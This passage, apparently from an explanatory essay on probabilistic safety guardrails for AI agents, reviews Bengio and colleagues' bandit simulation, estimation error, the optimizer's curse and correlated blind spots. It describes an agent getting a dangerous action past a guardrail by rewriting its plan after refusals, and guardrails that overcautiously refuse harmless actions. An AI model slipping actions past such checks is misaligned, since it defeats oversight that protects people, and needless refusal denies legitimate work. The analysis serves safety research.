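The main difficulty is how small α must be. Suppose that the true hypothesis takes twenty bits to write down, so its prior is about one in a million, and the designer wants δ = 0.05. Then α must be below about one in 20 million. Any hypothesis under which the action is certain to cause harm can block it if the hypothesis has a posterior above that level, however strong the case for acting. Nobody knows the prior of the true hypothesis in advance, so nobody can confirm that a larger α is safe.

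### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues compared these rules in a simulation. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see, and its average reward is the number of "yes" features that also appear in a hidden list. Rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first, and each reward is evidence about which list is correct.

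If a reward exceeds a set threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about equal to the best lever's expected reward, and a lever whose expected reward equals the threshold explodes half the time. The agent favours levers with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety. The researchers compare this with a company whose profits conflict with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 turns and ends early if the guardrail rejects every lever.

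They ran 10,000 episodes for each of four guardrails at several rejection thresholds.

| Guardrail | What it compares with the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Harm probability under the true list | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Averaging | Harm probability averaged over the posterior | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths and usually less reward than the cheating guardrail at higher ones |
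| Largest π × h | Harm score of the hypothesis with the largest product | Very cautious |
| Most harmful kept hypothesis | Highest harm score in the set defined by α | From almost no refusals (α near 1) to almost total refusal (α near 0) |

Even the guardrail that used the true harm probabilities allowed many deaths at a threshold of 0.1. If every allowed lever had a harm probability of exactly 0.1, an agent would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 turns. The threshold applied to each pull separately and did not limit the total risk.

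At middling values of α, the most-harmful-hypothesis rule did about as well as averaging, with more deaths and less reward in some settings and the reverse in others. At small values, the agent survived by refusing nearly everything. Nothing in the experiment suggests the rule can be much safer than averaging without also being much less useful. The experiment does not test the case the rule seems best suited to, where a true and dangerous hypothesis has very little posterior probability, because all 1,024 lists started with equal probability.

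A separate test checked the bound over 10,000 episodes in which the agent chose levers at random and never died. At larger values of α, the bound was above the true harm probability far more often than the theory guarantees, but with 1,024 equally likely lists the theory guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. For levers with a true harm probability of 0.5, the bound was usually too low when α was large. The overall success came from the less dangerous levers, but a guardrail's designer cares most about the dangerous ones.

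The best argument for this rule concerns harm that data cannot reveal. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses that agree on every observation so far. Under the first, the harm signal means that harm occurred, and under the second, it means that a sensor recorded harm. Their predictions differ only if someone tampers with the sensor, so until then no evidence can change their relative plausibility. If the first hypothesis starts out a thousandth as probable as the second, it stays that way, and an average of their predictions might make the danger of tampering look negligible. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both hypotheses and can refuse the first act of tampering, provided that the first hypothesis counts tampering as harm.

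The corresponding drawback is that some simple hypothesis may always fit the data and always label a harmless action as harmful. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour could help. In the hospital, the guardrail might refuse every deletion until an administrator had carried out similar deletions often enough to discredit the hypotheses that predict harm.

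### Errors in the calculation itself

All these rules take for granted that the code, the prior and the harm scores are right. Ord and colleagues wrote about scientific reports that give extremely low probabilities of catastrophe, and their argument applies directly to guardrails. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the report's argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

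A report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would mean a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a guardrail's search has missed harmful hypotheses holding 0.001 of the posterior. That possibility adds 10⁻⁵ to the expected probability of harm. If the reported estimate is 10⁻⁹, the addition is 10,000 times larger, so halving the estimate's standard error makes no practical difference. If the threshold is 10⁻⁶, the guardrail should refuse however many draws it takes from the same search. The decision could change only if the chance of having missed such hypotheses, or their share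 of the posterior, were lower.

A 1% chance of a serious mistake is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that the top ones do. They also cite hospital studies that put the rate of dosing errors at 1% to 2%, even though hospital staff have strong reasons to get the arithmetic right. Longer arguments have more places to go wrong. A key safety analysis for a particle collider in New York State, which bounded the risk of one kind of disaster at two in a billion per year of operation, used about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The collider had run for five years before two other researchers found a gap in its safety argument. After they repaired it, the bound on the risk was lower than before,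 so a flawed argument does not imply a dangerous collider. But until the gap was repaired, nobody knew that the corrected bound would be lower.

For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that the upper bound on the risk must mostly reflect the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

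One objection is that a mistake could equally have made the estimate too high. Ord and colleagues agree that this is generally true, but almost any other value is higher than an extremely low estimate. They also consider the chance that their own method is wrong. Even if that chance were 90%, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

A more serious objection for a guardrail is that the same reasoning could forbid everything. No search can prove that reading a text file is harmless. If the guardrail adds 0.00001 to the expected p of every action, it will refuse all of them at a threshold of one in a million. *Probing the Improbable* replies with the example of dropping a pencil. With no plausible mechanism for disaster, dropping it is no more likely to end the world than not dropping it, so the expected losses from the two choices cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar*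 (2023) responds to the same worry about AI risk by arguing that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. That may answer critics of AI safety policy, but it does not help a guardrail judge single actions whose probability of harm is around one in a million.

The pencil argument helps because it makes the allowance for error depend on the action. Reading a file and declining to read it have similar unknown risks, so the allowance cancels from p − p₀. Deleting a directory can go wrong in an obvious way that leaving it alone can't. A designer could set the allowance for each type of action from how often that type has caused unforeseen accidents.

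The allowance shrinks if a second, independent check would also have to fail. Two independent searches, each with a 1% chance of missing the harmful group, would both miss it one time in 10,000, and the contribution would fall from 0.00001 to 0.0000001. Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication and opposing teams, one trying to measure the risk and the other trying to demonstrate it. Two searches that use the same language model and scorer are not independent.

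### Agents that offer many actions

Because the guardrail allows only actions with low estimates, it tends to underestimate the total risk it has accepted. Suppose it checks 1,000 actions like the one in the three-group example, each with a true p of 0.01, using 100 fresh draws per action, and allows those with an estimate below 0.005. In about 905 of the checks, the draws miss the billing job, so the estimate is 0.001 and the guardrail allows the action. The estimates for the allowed actions add up to 0.9 expected accidents, but the true figure is about 9. The estimates are right on average over all 1,000 actions, but the guardrail refused the actions whose high estimates offset the low ones.

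Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the general effect in decision analysis. Someone who chooses the option with the best estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the choice favours options whose values happened to be overestimated. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the choice itself can still be sensible. However, the naive estimate of how well it will turn out tends to be too high.

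The same problem arises when an agent picks plans by their estimated safety. Suppose it has three equally risky plans, and the errors in the guardrail's risk estimates are normally distributed on a log scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. On average, the lowest of the three estimates is too low by 0.85 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about seven. With 30 equally risky plans, the factor is about 100.

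The effect weakens as the plans differ more in true risk. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, if each option is one standard deviation better than the next, the chooser picks the best of three 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. If the options are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.07. The original paper printed 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation, which is the kind of mistake Ord and colleagues have in mind.

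An agent can get past a guardrail by repeatedly proposing actions, without comparing their estimates. If the guardrail wrongly passes 5% of dangerous actions, and its errors on different actions are independent, an agent that proposes 20 dangerous actions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). An agent can do this without malice, by rewriting its plan after each refusal until a version passes.

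To bring the chance of passing a dangerous action back to 5% over 20 offers, each check must pass one only 0.26% of the time. In the three-group example, that takes about 5,960 draws per action, twice the 2,995 that give a 5% failure rate for one action. For 1,000 offers, it takes about 9,870. The number of draws rises slowly because each additional 1,000 or so cuts the chance of missing the group by nearly two thirds. But this works only if the search can find the group at a known rate. If it never finds billing jobs, extra draws don't make a dangerous action less likely to pass, on the first offer or any later one.

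The guardrail should also keep the hypotheses it has found. If an agent resubmits a refused action and the guardrail starts again with 100 new draws, it has a 90% chance of missing the billing-job hypothesis that caused the refusal. Adding the new draws to the old ones prevents this. Hypotheses found for one action are worth scoring against similar actions, since a nightly job that reads one directory may well read neighbouring ones.

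Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate with Bayesian methods, as the expected p does. In the example of 1,000 actions, a designer who knew from audits that such actions usually have a neglected group would give each clean run an expected p near 0.01, and the guardrail would refuse them all. But the adjustment must use the right population, because an audit of ordinary actions is weak evidence about actions that an agent has learned to get past the guardrail.

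### Errors shared across many decisions

If the errors on separate actions were independent, they would largely cancel over many decisions, even with a poor estimator. In the three-group example, the standard error of a single estimate is 284% of p, but the sum of 1,000 independent estimates has a standard error of only about 9% of the true total. The operator could therefore estimate fairly accurately how many accidents to expect if all the actions went ahead, but would not know which actions were dangerous.

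A guardrail's errors are unlikely to be independent, because it uses the same language model, scorer and prompt for every action. A search that overlooks billing jobs on one server will overlook them on the next, so checking more actions doesn't reveal what the search misses. If the guardrail reuses one set of hypotheses for all 1,000 actions, its estimated total, like a single estimate, is a tenth of the true value in nine runs out of ten.

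Bengio also notes that errors in proposing and checking actions are linked, because the same network does both in his design. A hypothesis missing from one task is missing from the other. The agent therefore cannot deliberately exploit a danger that it doesn't represent, but nothing will catch that danger if the agent runs into it by accident. Bengio's remedy is to make sure that the network has learned every theory people have written down, so that it could miss only what people also miss.

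Shared errors also bear on LawZero's safety theorem. The 2026 paper sets aside honest mistakes that are uncoordinated, but a blind spot in the search is an honest mistake that produces errors as aligned across queries as coordinated ones. The theorem depends on training not making dangerous predictors much more common than they were among randomly initialised ones. A training set that never mentioned billing jobs could make them much more common, even if no one rewarded that outcome.

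When losses add up, shared errors do not change the expected-loss calculation. Suppose an operator allows 1,000 actions, each with a probability of harm of 0.01 if the estimator has a blind spot and 0.001 if not, and the chance of a blind spot is one half. The expected number of accidents is 5.5 whether the blind spot is common to all the actions or arises separately for each. But if it is common, the operator gets either about one accident or about ten. Ten hospitals that lose their records in the same week cannot send patients to one another, so the harm may be more than ten times that of a single loss. A threshold that considers each action separately is then too lenient. Bengio and colleagues accordingly give their guardrail two limits, one on the risk of each answer and one on the added risk of the whole deployment.

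For common harms, an operator can detect shared errors by comparing the number of accidents with the sum of the estimates. Nine accidents among the 905 allowed actions would be very hard to attribute to chance if the estimates summed to less than one. The comparison fails for rare harms. If the guardrail allowed 1,000 actions with an estimated probability of harm of one in a million each, and the true probability was one in 100,000, there would still be a 99% chance of no accidents.
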